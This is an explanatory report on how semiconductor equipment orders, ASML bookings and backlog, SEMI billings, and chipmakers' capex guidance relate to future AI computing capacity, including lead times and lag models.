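# Semiconductor Equipment Orders as a Leading Indicator of AI Compute

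## How a tool order becomes AI computing power

Semiconductor equipment, which the industry calls tools, is the machinery that turns blank silicon discs (wafers) into finished chips. Chipmakers order tools months or years before the chips exist, so the orders might be an early sign of how much AI compute is coming. AI compute is the computing capacity of chips built to train and run AI models. Analysts measure it in operations per second, in the equivalent number of some standard chip, or in gigawatts of power drawn.

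A leading indicator is a statistic that tends to turn before the thing a forecaster wants to predict. Building permits are a standard example, since a builder needs a permit before starting a house. Equipment figures already serve as a leading indicator in the chip industry. The trade outlet eeNews Europe, in *ASML reports €32.7bn sales*, described the outlook of ASML, a Dutch toolmaker, as "often a leading indicator for capital spending". But capital spending does not translate directly into AI compute, because a chipmaker's capital expenditure (capex) pays for buildings as well as tools, and many of those tools will make chips for phones and cars.

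To be useful as leading indicators, today's tool orders and chipmakers' capex must predict AI compute several years ahead, and do so better than extending the trend. The second condition is harder to meet. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI describes AI compute capacity as growing exponentially, and anyone can extend an exponential curve without any data on tool orders. Those data are worth collecting if they reveal a change in the growth rate before it happens.

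### What the tools do, and who buys them

Chipmakers build chips in layers at fabrication plants, or fabs. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes the cycle for a single layer. One tool deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography tool then shines light through a stencil, called a mask, to print the circuit pattern. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and reactive gases etch away the excess material. Sometimes a beam of ions then adjusts the electrical properties of the silicon. The fab removes the remaining chemical and the cycle starts again. A wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of the most advanced in mass production, according to Dylan Patel in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, which tracks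 fabs, tools and data centres and sells the data.

The main tool families correspond to the steps in this cycle. ASML dominates lithography and sells two kinds of machine. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) tools, which print the finest layers. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) tools are older and cheaper and still print most of the layers in a chip. The large suppliers of etch and deposition tools are two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Applied Materials lists etch, deposition and rapid heating among the steps its machines perform, in the *Industry Segment Operations* section of its annual filing. Lam has the largest share of the etch market and the second largest in deposition, according to Morningstar's *Lam Research Corp* profile. KLA, also American, specialises in inspection tools, which look for defects and measure whether each layer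 is aligned with the one below.

Together these machines make up wafer fab equipment (WFE), a term also used for the yearly spending on them. SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, forecast in July that this spending would reach $143.9 billion in 2026. SEMI separately counts the machines that test and package finished chips. Though the packaging category is small, at a forecast $6.7 billion, packaging was the step that limited AI chip production most in late 2024 and early 2025, and someone tracking only WFE would have missed it.

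Chipmaking tools have few buyers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors for the leading American AI chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make memory, and Samsung and Intel also make processors. A group of Chinese chipmakers buys heavily too. SEMI expects China to remain the largest destination for equipment spending through 2028, although Patel notes that all of ASML's EUV revenue comes from outside China. Much of the world's tool spending therefore goes to fabs that do not make the most advanced AI chips.

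Nvidia, Google and the other companies that design AI chips are mostly absent from this list because they order chips from chipmakers, which order the tools. An AI company rents computing power from a cloud provider, the provider buys chips from Nvidia, Nvidia buys wafers from TSMC, and TSMC decides how many machines it needs. By the time an AI company's plans affect a toolmaker's orders, at least three other companies have applied their own judgement.

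### One chip through the chain

Nvidia planned to release Rubin, an AI chip whose main processor is made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, towards the end of 2026. Producing a chip like this starts with building a fab, a shell around a clean room where fans replace all the air every three seconds because stray particles ruin wafers. Construction takes two to three years, and the risk at this stage is that companies don't start. Memory makers, for example, lost money in 2023 and stopped building, and by early 2026, Patel says, they had "nowhere to put the tools".

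While the building goes up, the chipmaker arranges its tools. It usually shares a forecast of its needs, called a soft order, before it commits to a purchase. It still commits early. Most of what ASML booked in the last quarter of 2025 was for 2027, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. A chipmaker whose plans change can postpone or shrink the purchase, which is the weakness of this link.

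Delivering an EUV machine takes many months. ASML assembles and tests it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces out on several planes, then rebuilds and retests it inside the customer's fab. A machine can be finished before the customer has a clean room ready for it, which is one reason ASML expected its 2026 shipments to fall mostly in the second half of the year.

The chipmaker then qualifies the new tool by running trial wafers through it and the rest of the line until enough of the chips work. Sales of High NA, ASML's newest generation of EUV machines, have come well before high-volume production. ASML booked revenue in 2025 for four machines that went to research sites, and customers had run more than 400,000 wafers through High NA machines by the end of that year. ASML expects the machines to begin supporting high-volume production in 2027. The danger during qualification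 is that a new process improves too slowly. ASML (2024) reported in its third-quarter results that such slow starts had led customers to delay several fabs and, with them, their need for EUV tools.

Once the line is qualified, wafer production can begin. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, and an alignment error of a few nanometres in any layer can ruin the chip. The line may also make chips that aren't for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking gear.

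Without fast memory, an AI processor spends its time waiting for data. Rubin therefore sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are layers of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) wired together. Patel calculates that one stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while conventional memory along the same length of chip edge would move 64 to 128 gigabytes. However, a wafer used for HBM yields roughly a quarter as many bits as one used for ordinary DRAM. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and if they don't make enough, finished processors can't be put to use. A shortage began in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to last through 2027.

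Packaging connects the processor to its memory. TSMC's method for AI chips, CoWoS, places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon that carries thousands of short connections between them. If there are too few packaging lines, working processors and memory will sit unused. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, and the shortage of capacity eased only as TSMC added lines.

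The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, into a server and then into a rack with power supplies, cooling and network cables. Even a shortage of circuit boards can stop it at this stage. According to Patel, this is why TSMC asked board makers about their capacity when Nvidia kept wanting more wafers. The rack then goes into a data centre. Amazon has built one in eight months, far less time than a fab takes, but data centres still run late. Patel said in March 2026 that some cloud companies were bringing less capacity online than they had promised because of such delays.

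The supply of AI computing power is limited by whichever input is scarcest, and that input keeps changing. According to Epoch AI, it shifted from packaging to HBM during 2025. According to Patel, it is clean rooms in 2026 and 2027, and EUV tools from 2028 or 2029. An order for wafer tools directly affects AI compute when those tools are the scarcest input. At other times, a chipmaker can install every tool on schedule and the number of working AI chips will barely change.

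### A ceiling or an expectation

There are two ways to understand what a tool order reveals, and they lead to different forecasts.

On one view, the supply of tools physically limits how many chips can be made. Every wafer must pass through a lithography machine to get its pattern, each machine handles a limited number of wafers an hour, and fabs cannot quickly add more machines. Knowing how many tools the world's fabs will have in 2028 would therefore give an upper bound on the number of chips they can make that year. The bound would not predict actual output, but it would still be valuable because it could show that the AI industry's announced plans, which are stated in gigawatts, cannot all be carried out.

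Recent events favour this reading. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reported in October that ASML's plan to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, and perhaps another 30% in 2028, would not fully meet demand. Google met a similar limit one step down the supply chain. When it recognised its own need for AI chips in late 2025 and asked TSMC for more, TSMC replied, by Patel's account, that it had sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10% extra for 2026.

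On the other reading, an order reflects what a chipmaker expects to sell. TSMC and SK Hynix have money at stake when they buy tools, and they know things about demand that outsiders do not. ASML (2026) said in April that its customers were speeding up their expansion plans because of long-term agreements with their own buyers. Those agreements are mostly private, so the resulting tool orders could contain new information about future compute. The link between chip buyers and tool orders may also be getting more direct. Epoch AI mentions reports that large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including EUV machines.

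Equipment orders reflect expectations that can be wrong, and the errors may all be in the same direction. Patel argues that caution builds up along the supply chain. The AI companies know they need some amount X, Nvidia prepares for a little less, and some suppliers further back prepare for half of X, because they have lived through several busts and do not believe the numbers. If Patel is right, orders will understate AI compute for as long as the boom lasts. In a slump, the bias could reverse. Patel sells forecasts that are higher than the industry's own, which is a reason to treat the claim with caution, but the industry has revised its forecasts upward, as the claim implies. SEMI (2025) forecast in December that WFE spending would reach $135.2 billion in 2027. Seven months later, its figures implied about $175 billion.

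A forecaster who took the fab postponements of 2024 as a bad sign for AI would have been wrong. ASML's customers delayed EUV purchases in the same quarter that ASML described AI demand as strong, because the weakness came from other markets and from certain chipmakers' troubles with new processes. Spending on components for the four designers' AI chips then more than doubled, from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. This is an imperfect test, since tools ordered in late 2024 would have affected output only in 2026 or later.

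The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different time horizons. Chipmakers' expectations two or three years ago determined how many tools are in place this year. One year ahead, the number of tools is close to a hard limit on AI chip output, although chipmakers can upgrade existing machines and AI chip buyers can outbid phone makers for wafers. Four years ahead, the limit can still change. In March 2026 Patel thought that ASML would make a little over 100 EUV tools a year by the end of the decade, even if it expanded very aggressively. In July ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV tools at about 65 in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Both increases would bring capacity to between 104 and 110 tools a year, about two years earlier than Patel expected.

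By October even that looked too low to ASML. It was studying how to go further, and some customers were already talking about orders for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that these talks are not sales, and that the shortage ASML describes is a gap between its plans and its customers' forecasts. If the customers lower their forecasts, the shortage will disappear even if ASML builds no extra machines.

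## What the order figures measure and which are still published

Toolmakers count an order only once the customer has committed to it, so chipmakers' talks with ASML about machines for 2029 and 2030 do not enter any published order figure. After that commitment, an order passes through several stages, each with its own statistic, and forecasters who confuse these statistics can mistake a rise in orders for a fall. Forecasters also have fewer of these statistics than they had ten years ago, because the trade associations and ASML have stopped publishing most of their order figures and now report mainly on machines already delivered.

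### From booking to bill

Bookings are the value of the orders a toolmaker accepts in a period. In its 2025 results release, ASML (2026) counts an order only after accepting the customer's written authorisation. Net bookings are usually bookings minus cancelled orders. ASML also includes inflation-related adjustments, so its bookings rise when a customer agrees to pay more for machines it has already ordered, even if nobody orders another machine.

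Billings are the total a toolmaker invoices in a period. They are close to the sales in its accounts, though the dates can differ. For some customers, ASML ships a machine before final testing and records the sale only after the customer formally accepts it.

Backlog is the value of accepted orders that the toolmaker has not yet recorded as sales. The book-to-bill ratio is bookings divided by billings, and a ratio above 1 means orders are coming in faster than machines are shipping.

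Capex guidance comes from the buyer. A chipmaker tells investors how much it expects to spend on buildings and tools in the current or coming year, usually as a range, and can change it at any quarterly report.

A simple identity connects the toolmaker's figures:

closing backlog = opening backlog + net bookings − system sales ± adjustments

The identity uses system sales because ASML's bookings and backlog cover only machines. Of its €32,667 million in total sales in 2025, €8,193 million came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had. That leaves system sales of €24,474 million. ASML started the year with a backlog of €35,938 million and booked €28,035 million. In millions of euros, the closing backlog should therefore have been:

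35,938 + 28,035 − 24,474 = 39,499

ASML reported €38,797 million, about €0.7 billion less than the identity gives, and did not explain the difference in the release. Exchange rates or changes to existing orders could account for it. The gap is under 2% of the total, so the identity is accurate enough for forecasting.

Subtracting total sales instead of system sales gives a closing backlog of €31.3 billion, which is €7.5 billion too low. The same mistake distorts the book-to-bill ratio. ASML's bookings for 2025 were 1.15 times its system sales, which indicates growth, but 0.86 times its total sales, which looks like a decline.

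Even the correct ratio can mislead. In 2024 ASML booked €18.9 billion and had system sales of €21.8 billion, a ratio of 0.87, yet system sales rose 12% in 2025. Sales could grow because ASML entered 2025 with a backlog of about 20 months at the 2024 rate of sales. With a backlog that long, a poor year for orders reduces sales only a year or two later, and may not reduce them at all if orders recover first.

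### What a total in money hides

ASML sold 327 lithography machines in 2025, 22% fewer than the 418 it sold in 2024. Revenue from system sales still rose by 12%, because customers bought fewer of the cheaper DUV machines (279, down from 374) and more of the expensive EUV machines (48, up from 44). The EUV count, which grew by 9%, is the most relevant of these numbers for forecasting AI compute.

A count of machines misses increases in their speed. ASML's current standard EUV model processes up to 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor. ASML also upgrades machines that customers already own, and in 2025 these upgrades moved a substantial part of its EUV revenue from the systems line of its accounts to the services line. Upgrades can increase a fab's output, as new machines do, but bookings and backlog exclude them. Service and upgrade revenue grew by 26% in 2025, about twice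 as fast as system sales. Because that revenue includes routine maintenance, outsiders cannot tell how much capacity the upgrades added.

The main limitation of a money total is that it doesn't show what the tools will make. SEMI's July forecast for 2026 partly addresses this by dividing equipment sales by use. "Foundry and logic" covers contract chipmakers such as TSMC and makers of processors. NAND is the flash memory in storage drives.

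| Use | 2026 forecast ($ billion) | Share of total | Growth on 2025 | Connection with AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and logic | 78.0 | 47% | 18.9% | Processors |
| DRAM | 38.8 | 23% | 39.0% | HBM |
| NAND | 13.9 | 8% | 30.7% | Data-centre storage only |
| Other wafer fab equipment | 13.2 | 8% | not given | Unclear |
| Test | 15.3 | 9% | 31.0% | Checking processors and HBM |
| Assembly and packaging | 6.7 | 4% | 9.6% | Joining processors and HBM |
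| Total | 165.9 | 100% | 23.2% | |

Four of these categories (foundry and logic, DRAM, test, and packaging) bear directly on AI chips, but none is limited to AI. SEMI attributes the growth in foundry and logic to AI accelerators, high-performance computing and premium phone processors. The foundry and logic figure also includes tools for older processes, and the four big AI chip designers took only about a ninth of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Counting the whole $78 billion as investment in AI would therefore greatly overstate it.

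The DRAM figure is somewhat more informative. SEMI attributes much of its upward revision for wafer tools to DRAM for HBM, and it expects DRAM equipment to grow twice as fast as foundry and logic equipment. But it does not say how much of the $38.8 billion is for HBM, and the same tools can make memory for laptops.

Test equipment sales may track AI demand more closely than the category's size suggests. They rose 55% in 2025, and SEMI partly attributes the continuing growth to the stricter performance and reliability requirements of AI and HBM devices. Packaging equipment is the slowest-growing category. It includes tools for ordinary packages as well as the advanced ones AI chips need, so a boom in CoWoS lines could be hard to see in its sales figures. Some lithography machines are also built for packaging rather than for making chips on wafers. ASML shipped its first model designed for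 advanced packaging in 2025.

Regional figures can help where a region has only a few buyers. Worldwide equipment sales rose by 15% to $135 billion in 2025. In South Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix, they rose by 26% to $25.8 billion, which SEMI attributed to investment in HBM and DRAM. In North America, where most of the AI companies are, equipment sales fell by 20%. Sales are counted in the region where the fab is, and the fabs that supply American AI companies are mostly in Asia.

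### How the public order series ended

SEMI's book-to-bill ratio was the main public guide to tool orders for 25 years. It covered toolmakers based in North America and their customers worldwide. Each month SEMI averaged bookings and billings over three months, then divided bookings by billings. In the last release, for December 2016, bookings were $1.99 billion and billings were $1.87 billion, a ratio of 1.06. SEMI's *Historical Book-to-Bill Report (1991-2016) and Billings Report (1991-2025)* contains the full series.

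The ratio could change quickly. YCharts' *SEMI North American Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers Book-to-Bill Ratio* (2017) records a rise from 0.75 in October 2012 to 1.11 in January 2013. Its long-run average was 0.999, about what one would expect, since toolmakers eventually either deliver an order or lose it. The ratio therefore indicated whether business was speeding up or slowing down, but readers needed the dollar figures to know by how much.

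The book-to-bill ratio sometimes rose when orders fell. In a monthly table that Semiconductor Digest (2017) printed with the final ratio, bookings fell 11% between August and September 2016, from $1.75 billion to $1.57 billion. The ratio rose from 1.03 to 1.05 because billings fell even more.

SEMI ended the series because some of the companies supplying the data had changed their own reporting and no longer considered orders necessary to their analysis. It kept collecting bookings only for "back-end" equipment, meaning the tools for test, assembly and packaging, which was by far the smaller part of the series (SEMI, 2017). The old series would be of limited use for AI today because it left out ASML and Tokyo Electron, which are not based in North America, and so never included an order for an EUV machine.

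Billings figures are still published, unlike bookings figures, but they have become less visible. SEMI stopped issuing a monthly press release on North American billings in February 2022, though it still distributes the report about three weeks after the end of each month.

Japan's toolmakers once had a similar series. CIOL (2008) reported that the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ) put their book-to-bill ratio at 0.76 in April 2008. Orders were down 35% from a year earlier, but billings were down only 20%. Billings alone would have shown a milder downturn than the one toolmakers were already facing.

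SEAJ's monthly release now includes billings but no orders to compare them with. According to *Japanese Semiconductor Equipment Industry Posts June 2026 Billings of ¥513,610 million* (2026), the three-month average of billings was 27% higher in June than a year earlier.

That left the toolmakers' own reports, above all ASML's quarterly bookings. In January 2025 ASML said it would stop publishing those too from 2026. It called the figure too "lumpy" and blamed it for excessive swings in the share price, according to Reuters' *ASML to stop publishing most-closely watched metric*. ASML argued that its own forecasts were a better guide because they drew on discussions with chipmakers about their capacity plans.

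ASML's quarterly bookings varied widely. They rose from €2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to €7.1 billion in the fourth, and from €5.4 billion to €13.2 billion between the same quarters of 2025. The 2025 increase raised the book-to-bill ratio, measured against system sales, from 0.97 to 1.73. The €13.2 billion was about twice what analysts had expected, and it was the last quarterly bookings figure ASML published.

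Jumps of this size are normal for a company with few customers and very expensive products. ASML's two largest customers accounted for 38% of its sales in 2025. If one of them signs a large order in December instead of January, billions of euros in orders move into the earlier quarter, even though the number of machines in the world's fabs may not change.

Lumpiness is a weak reason to withhold order figures, because averaging them, as SEMI did, smooths it out. ASML's annual bookings rose 48%, from €18.9 billion in 2024 to €28.0 billion in 2025, a large change that doesn't depend on whether a customer signed just before or just after a quarter ended.

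ASML's claim about its forecasts is partly right. It hears about soft orders long before it books them, so its forecasts can include information that bookings lack. But the forecasts it publishes may leave that information out. In January 2026 it forecast sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for that year, but most of the orders from the record quarter were for 2027. Its forecast for 2030, €44 billion to €60 billion, had not changed since November 2024. ASML did say that customers had made "a marked step-up in their medium-term capacity plans", so readers could tell that demand was rising, but only the bookings gave them an idea of how much.

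### What is left

ASML still publishes its backlog once a year, so readers can estimate annual bookings by subtracting the opening backlog from the closing backlog and adding system sales. For 2025 this gives €27.3 billion, within 3% of the €28.0 billion that ASML reported.

If customers ordered heavily in the first quarter of 2026, outsiders will be able to confirm it only when ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, reports its year-end backlog, normally in late January 2027. In December 2026, the latest firm figure for ASML's orders is almost a year old.

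Forecasters can fill the gap with several other sources, which the table ranks by timeliness and firmness. A rank of 1 for timeliness means the source usually gives outsiders the longest notice before a tool arrives, and a rank of 1 for firmness means it records the strongest commitment by the buyer. The rankings are judgements, and sources with neighbouring ranks differ little.

| Source | Timeliness | Firmness | When it appears | What commits the buyer |
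|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' regulatory filings | 1 | 4 | Soon after a large purchase, at irregular intervals | A contract or a board's approval |
| Customer prepayments | 2 | 3 | Quarterly | Money already paid |
| Chipmakers' capex guidance | 3 | 6 | Quarterly, for the current or coming year | Nothing beyond reputation |
| Toolmakers' outlooks | 4 | 7 | Quarterly, mostly for the next quarter or year | Nothing, though existing orders support them |
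| ASML's backlog | 5 | 5 | Once a year | A written order |
| Customs data | 6 | 2 | Monthly, after shipment | A machine on its way |
| Billings | 7 | 1 | Monthly or quarterly, after delivery | An invoice |

Guidance and outlooks are among the earliest sources and the least firm. Regulatory filings and prepayments are also early, and they are firmer, but they are patchy or hard to interpret.

A regulatory filing is good evidence that a particular order exists, and it can include the supplier, the amount and the period of the purchase, which is more detail than ASML's bookings ever provided. But a forecaster can conclude very little from the absence of a filing, because whether a chipmaker has to file depends on the country's rules and the size of the deal, and a large buyer can split its purchases into smaller ones.

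Prepayments are deposits that customers pay before delivery. The toolmaker records them as liabilities because it owes the customer a machine. A deposit gives the buyer a reason to complete the purchase, but the size of deposits varies between contracts, and the total shrinks whenever the toolmaker delivers. Cash is a poor substitute for the liability figure. ASML's cash and short-term investments rose from €5.1 billion to €13.3 billion during its record quarter for bookings, but they had stood at €12.7 billion a year earlier, after a far weaker quarter for orders. Much of the rise may therefore be due to when customers usually pay, rather than to the record orders.

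Unlike a single toolmaker's figures, capex guidance covers all of a chipmaker's suppliers. But some of the money pays for tools ordered a year or more earlier, so a higher figure may reflect new orders or only the delivery of old ones. TSMC gives a rough split between advanced processes, older specialised ones, and packaging and other uses, which makes its guidance more useful.

Customs statistics record a machine when it crosses a border, sometimes before the toolmaker has counted the sale. Because ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands, Dutch exports to Taiwan and South Korea are a reasonable check on where the machines go. But customs categories are broad, so a forecaster usually has to guess from the price whether a shipment was an EUV machine.

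Billings are the most complete source and the last to arrive. On 3 December 2026, nine weeks after the third quarter ended, SEMI (2026) reported that worldwide billings for the quarter were 45% higher than a year before. They reached a record $48.84 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). Customers had ordered many of the machines long before the quarter ended.

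During a shortage, a toolmaker sells whatever it can build, so its billings and its outlook for the coming year depend on its own factories as much as on customer demand. ASML began 2026 with €38.8 billion of machine orders, more than its forecast for that year's machine sales, so the forecast was close to a production schedule. If customers had doubled their orders for 2028, neither the billings nor the outlook for 2026 would have had to change. The backlog would have risen at once, but ASML would not have published the increase until the following January.

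## How long it takes from order to output

A forecaster who knows the size of an order must also estimate when the tools will produce AI chips. For a tool ordered at the end of 2025, estimates based on published durations range from early 2027 to mid-2030. Much of the range depends on whether the chipmaker already has a clean room to put the tool in.

### Building the fab

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a brief from a Georgetown University policy institute, has the largest public sample of fab construction times. It covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or just under 1.9 years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia, with South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to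 918 in the 2010s.

These averages are probably too short for a fab that will make AI chips. They leave out the time for permits and design, and the thirty years of data include many fabs far simpler than today's. But they also leave out expansions of existing sites, which may be faster and which TSMC and Samsung often choose.

Other estimates vary, partly because they cover different stages of the process. SIA (2022), the American chip industry's trade association, put the average at 18 to 24 months. The engineering firm Exyte includes permitting and estimates about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Patel's estimate is two to three years. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave the same range in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), plus one to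 two years to ramp up production. Wei's total of three to five years runs to full output, while VerWey's average runs only to first production. VerWey's average already includes tool installation, so a forecaster who adds installation time to it will count that time twice.

### Getting the tools in

Sterling reported for Reuters in January 2025 that ASML took about six to 18 months to fill a new order. Lead times for etch and deposition tools had doubled to 12 months by August 2026, according to TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026), which relays Asian trade press. Advanced packaging and test tools took more than 18 months.

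Installation and qualification are harder to date because chipmakers seldom announce when a particular tool enters production, but TSMC's second fab in Arizona gives a rough idea. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in January, Wei said that the building was complete, tools would move in during 2026, and high-volume production would begin in the second half of 2027. The midpoints of those two periods are about 15 months apart.

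A whole fab takes longer to reach output than a single tool. A chipmaker that adds an etch machine to a working line has to match it to the existing machines, but doesn't have to develop the process again. Three months is a reasonable guess for this. Developing a new process to good yields and volumes takes about 24 weeks, according to a 2021 SIA article that the trade site EMSNow republished.

### From wafer to working server

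The same article reported that processing a wafer took 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cautions that these 2021 figures do not measure how fabs perform in 2026. They are still usable here because an error of a few weeks is small when construction and delivery times vary by a year or more.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes that TSMC finishes a processor wafer about 10 weeks before the designer sells the chip, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and CoWoS packaging, final assembly and final tests take about eight more. Ordinary chips take four to eight weeks to assemble and test, according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components. Nvidia sometimes holds finished chips for several quarters, so the gap between manufacture and sale can be much longer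 than 14 weeks.

Installing servers in a finished data centre may take another one to three months, though this is an assumption, not a measured average. Building the data centre need not add any time, because its owner can do so while the chips are in production. Amazon's fastest build took eight months, and cloud companies start much earlier on the parts that take longer. Patel says Google's capital spending for 2026 includes data-centre construction for 2027 and deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029. Cloud companies told Wei that they had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck.

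### What can happen at the same time

Adding up every duration would give a date that is far too late, because some stages overlap. A chipmaker can order tools while builders are still pouring concrete. It cannot qualify a tool before it has both the tool and a clean room, or process wafers for sale before the line works. In a formula:

first chips = max(clean room ready, tools delivered) + qualification + wafer processing + packaging

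The "max" means that the later of the two dates counts. A six-month delay at the toolmaker may not delay the first chips if the clean room is still a year away, but it pushes them back by six months if the clean room is already ready and empty.

Memory makers produce HBM while TSMC processes the processor wafers, and packaging can start only when both are available. Servers can start running only when the chips and the data centre are both ready.

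The rule also applies to the tools themselves. A new line needs lithography, etch, deposition and inspection machines, and it cannot run if any one of them is missing. Suppose it needs ten kinds of tool and each kind has a 90% chance of arriving on time. If the delays are independent, the chance that all ten arrive on time is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. So even if outsiders knew ASML's delivery dates exactly, they would know only the earliest date a new line could start.

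### One order, two fabs

Suppose a chipmaker orders a lithography tool in mid-November 2025. It might already have a finished clean room, or it might start building the fab the day it places the order.

For the finished clean room, the early date is based on six months for delivery, three months for qualification, 14 weeks for wafer processing and eight weeks from finished wafer to sale. The late date is based on 18 months, 12 months, 20 weeks and 14 weeks for the same steps.

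For the unbuilt fab, the early date uses the same short times for wafers and packaging, plus VerWey's Japanese average of 584 days, which already includes installation. The late date allows three years for construction, 12 months to install and qualify the tools, and the same long times for wafers and packaging.

| Milestone | Finished clean room, early | Finished clean room, late | Unbuilt fab, early | Unbuilt fab, late |
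|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool delivered | May 2026 | May 2027 | Before the line is ready | Before the clean room is ready |
| Line ready | August 2026 | May 2028 | June 2027 | November 2029 |
| First wafers finished | November 2026 | October 2028 | September 2027 | April 2030 |
| First AI chips | January 2027 | January 2029 | November 2027 | July 2030 |

Server installation would add the one to three months assumed above. The early dates require everything to go well, and permit delays, a failed process or a change of plan could add years to even the late dates.

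TSMC's schedules fall inside these ranges. Its second Arizona fab, which had a finished building and was waiting for tools in January 2026, should reach volume production in the second half of 2027. TSMC had started building its second fab in Japan by January 2026, and in April it scheduled volume production there for 2028.

The ranges for the two cases overlap by more than a year. A forecaster cannot tell from an order figure alone which case applies, and so needs a list of fabs under construction as well as a count of tools.

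### A whole quarter's orders

The orders of a single quarter go to many fabs and start producing at different times. Economists describe such a relation as a distributed lag, in which today's value of one quantity depends on many past values of another:

C(t) = w₀·O(t) + w₁·O(t−1) + w₂·O(t−2) + … + w_K·O(t−K)

Here C(t) is the production capacity that starts up in quarter t, O(t−k) is the capacity of the tools that chipmakers ordered k quarters earlier, and K is the longest delay that matters. Each weight wₖ is the share of ordered capacity that starts up k quarters after the order. If 30% starts up after six quarters, w₆ is 0.3. The weights add up to 1 if every order eventually turns into capacity, and to less than 1 if chipmakers cancel some.

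Epoch AI uses a small model of this kind for the last part of the chain. For processor wafers, the delay is ten weeks, or 10/13 of a quarter, so it assigns 77% of the wafers in a quarter's chip sales to the previous quarter and 23% to the quarter of sale. For packaging and HBM, with a delay of eight weeks, it assigns two-thirds to the previous quarter and one-third to the quarter of sale. Two weights are enough for these steps because the delays are short and fairly stable. Tool orders need many more weights, and estimating them properly would require installation dates that chipmakers mostly keep private.

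TSMC's Wei said that the company's 2026 capex would add little to output in 2026 and only marginally to output in 2027, TrendForce reported. This suggests that the weights are close to zero for the first year and small for the second. The delay is longer when measured from the order, because a chipmaker usually pays most of a tool's price some time after ordering it.

This invented example applies the weights to a sudden jump in orders. ASML's bookings in the last quarter of 2025 were about 2.4 times those of the quarter before, so suppose orders normally add 100 units of capacity a quarter, jump to 240 for one quarter and then return to 100. The table shows how much new capacity starts up each quarter if the queue at the toolmakers is short and if it is long.

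| Quarters after the jump | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, short queue | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New capacity, short queue | 128 | 156 | 142 | 114 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight, long queue | 0% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| New capacity, long queue | 100 | 114 | 128 | 135 | 128 | 121 | 114 |

Orders rise by 140%, but new capacity peaks at 56% above normal with the short queue and 35% above normal with the long one. The longer queue raises the average delay from 5.3 quarters to 7.4. Both queues eventually deliver the same extra 140 units. A forecaster who still used the short-queue weights after the queue had lengthened would predict 156 units for the fifth quarter, but only 114 would start up.

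### Longer waits in a boom

Delays grow in a boom because toolmakers cannot raise output as fast as customers place orders. The wait for a new order is roughly the backlog divided by the rate of delivery. ASML's backlog at the start of 2026 implies a wait of about 19 months at its 2025 rate of machine sales.

Reports from 2026 suggest that delays extend well beyond ASML. The Korean outlet ETNews, as relayed by TrendForce, reported that lead times at the five largest toolmakers grew to 1.5 to 2 times their earlier length. One South Korean supplier to TSMC and Micron needed six to eight months for some tools that used to take three or four. Some of the delay comes from parts, such as the radio-frequency power supplies that etch and deposition tools use to create plasma. Imported power supplies could take up to 24 months to arrive.

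These are second-hand trade reports, and some of the figures come from a Chinese article about how Chinese toolmakers could benefit from slow foreign suppliers. But ASML's finance chief also said in mid-2026 that customers had taken nearly all of the company's 2027 capacity for standard EUV machines. A chipmaker that ordered one in August 2026 would probably have had to wait until 2028.

During the previous chip shortage, scarce lenses, valves, pumps and microcontrollers also pushed lead times for important tools to a year and a half or more, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in AERI's *multiple shortages crippling chip manufacturing equipment makers*.

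Most of what ASML booked in late 2025 was for 2027, so delivery in the dated example would take roughly 13 to 25 months instead of six to 18. With a finished clean room and the same assumptions for the later stages, the first AI chips would appear between September 2027 and August 2029. The dates for the unbuilt fab hardly change, because a tool delivered in 2027 can still be there by the time the fab is ready for it.

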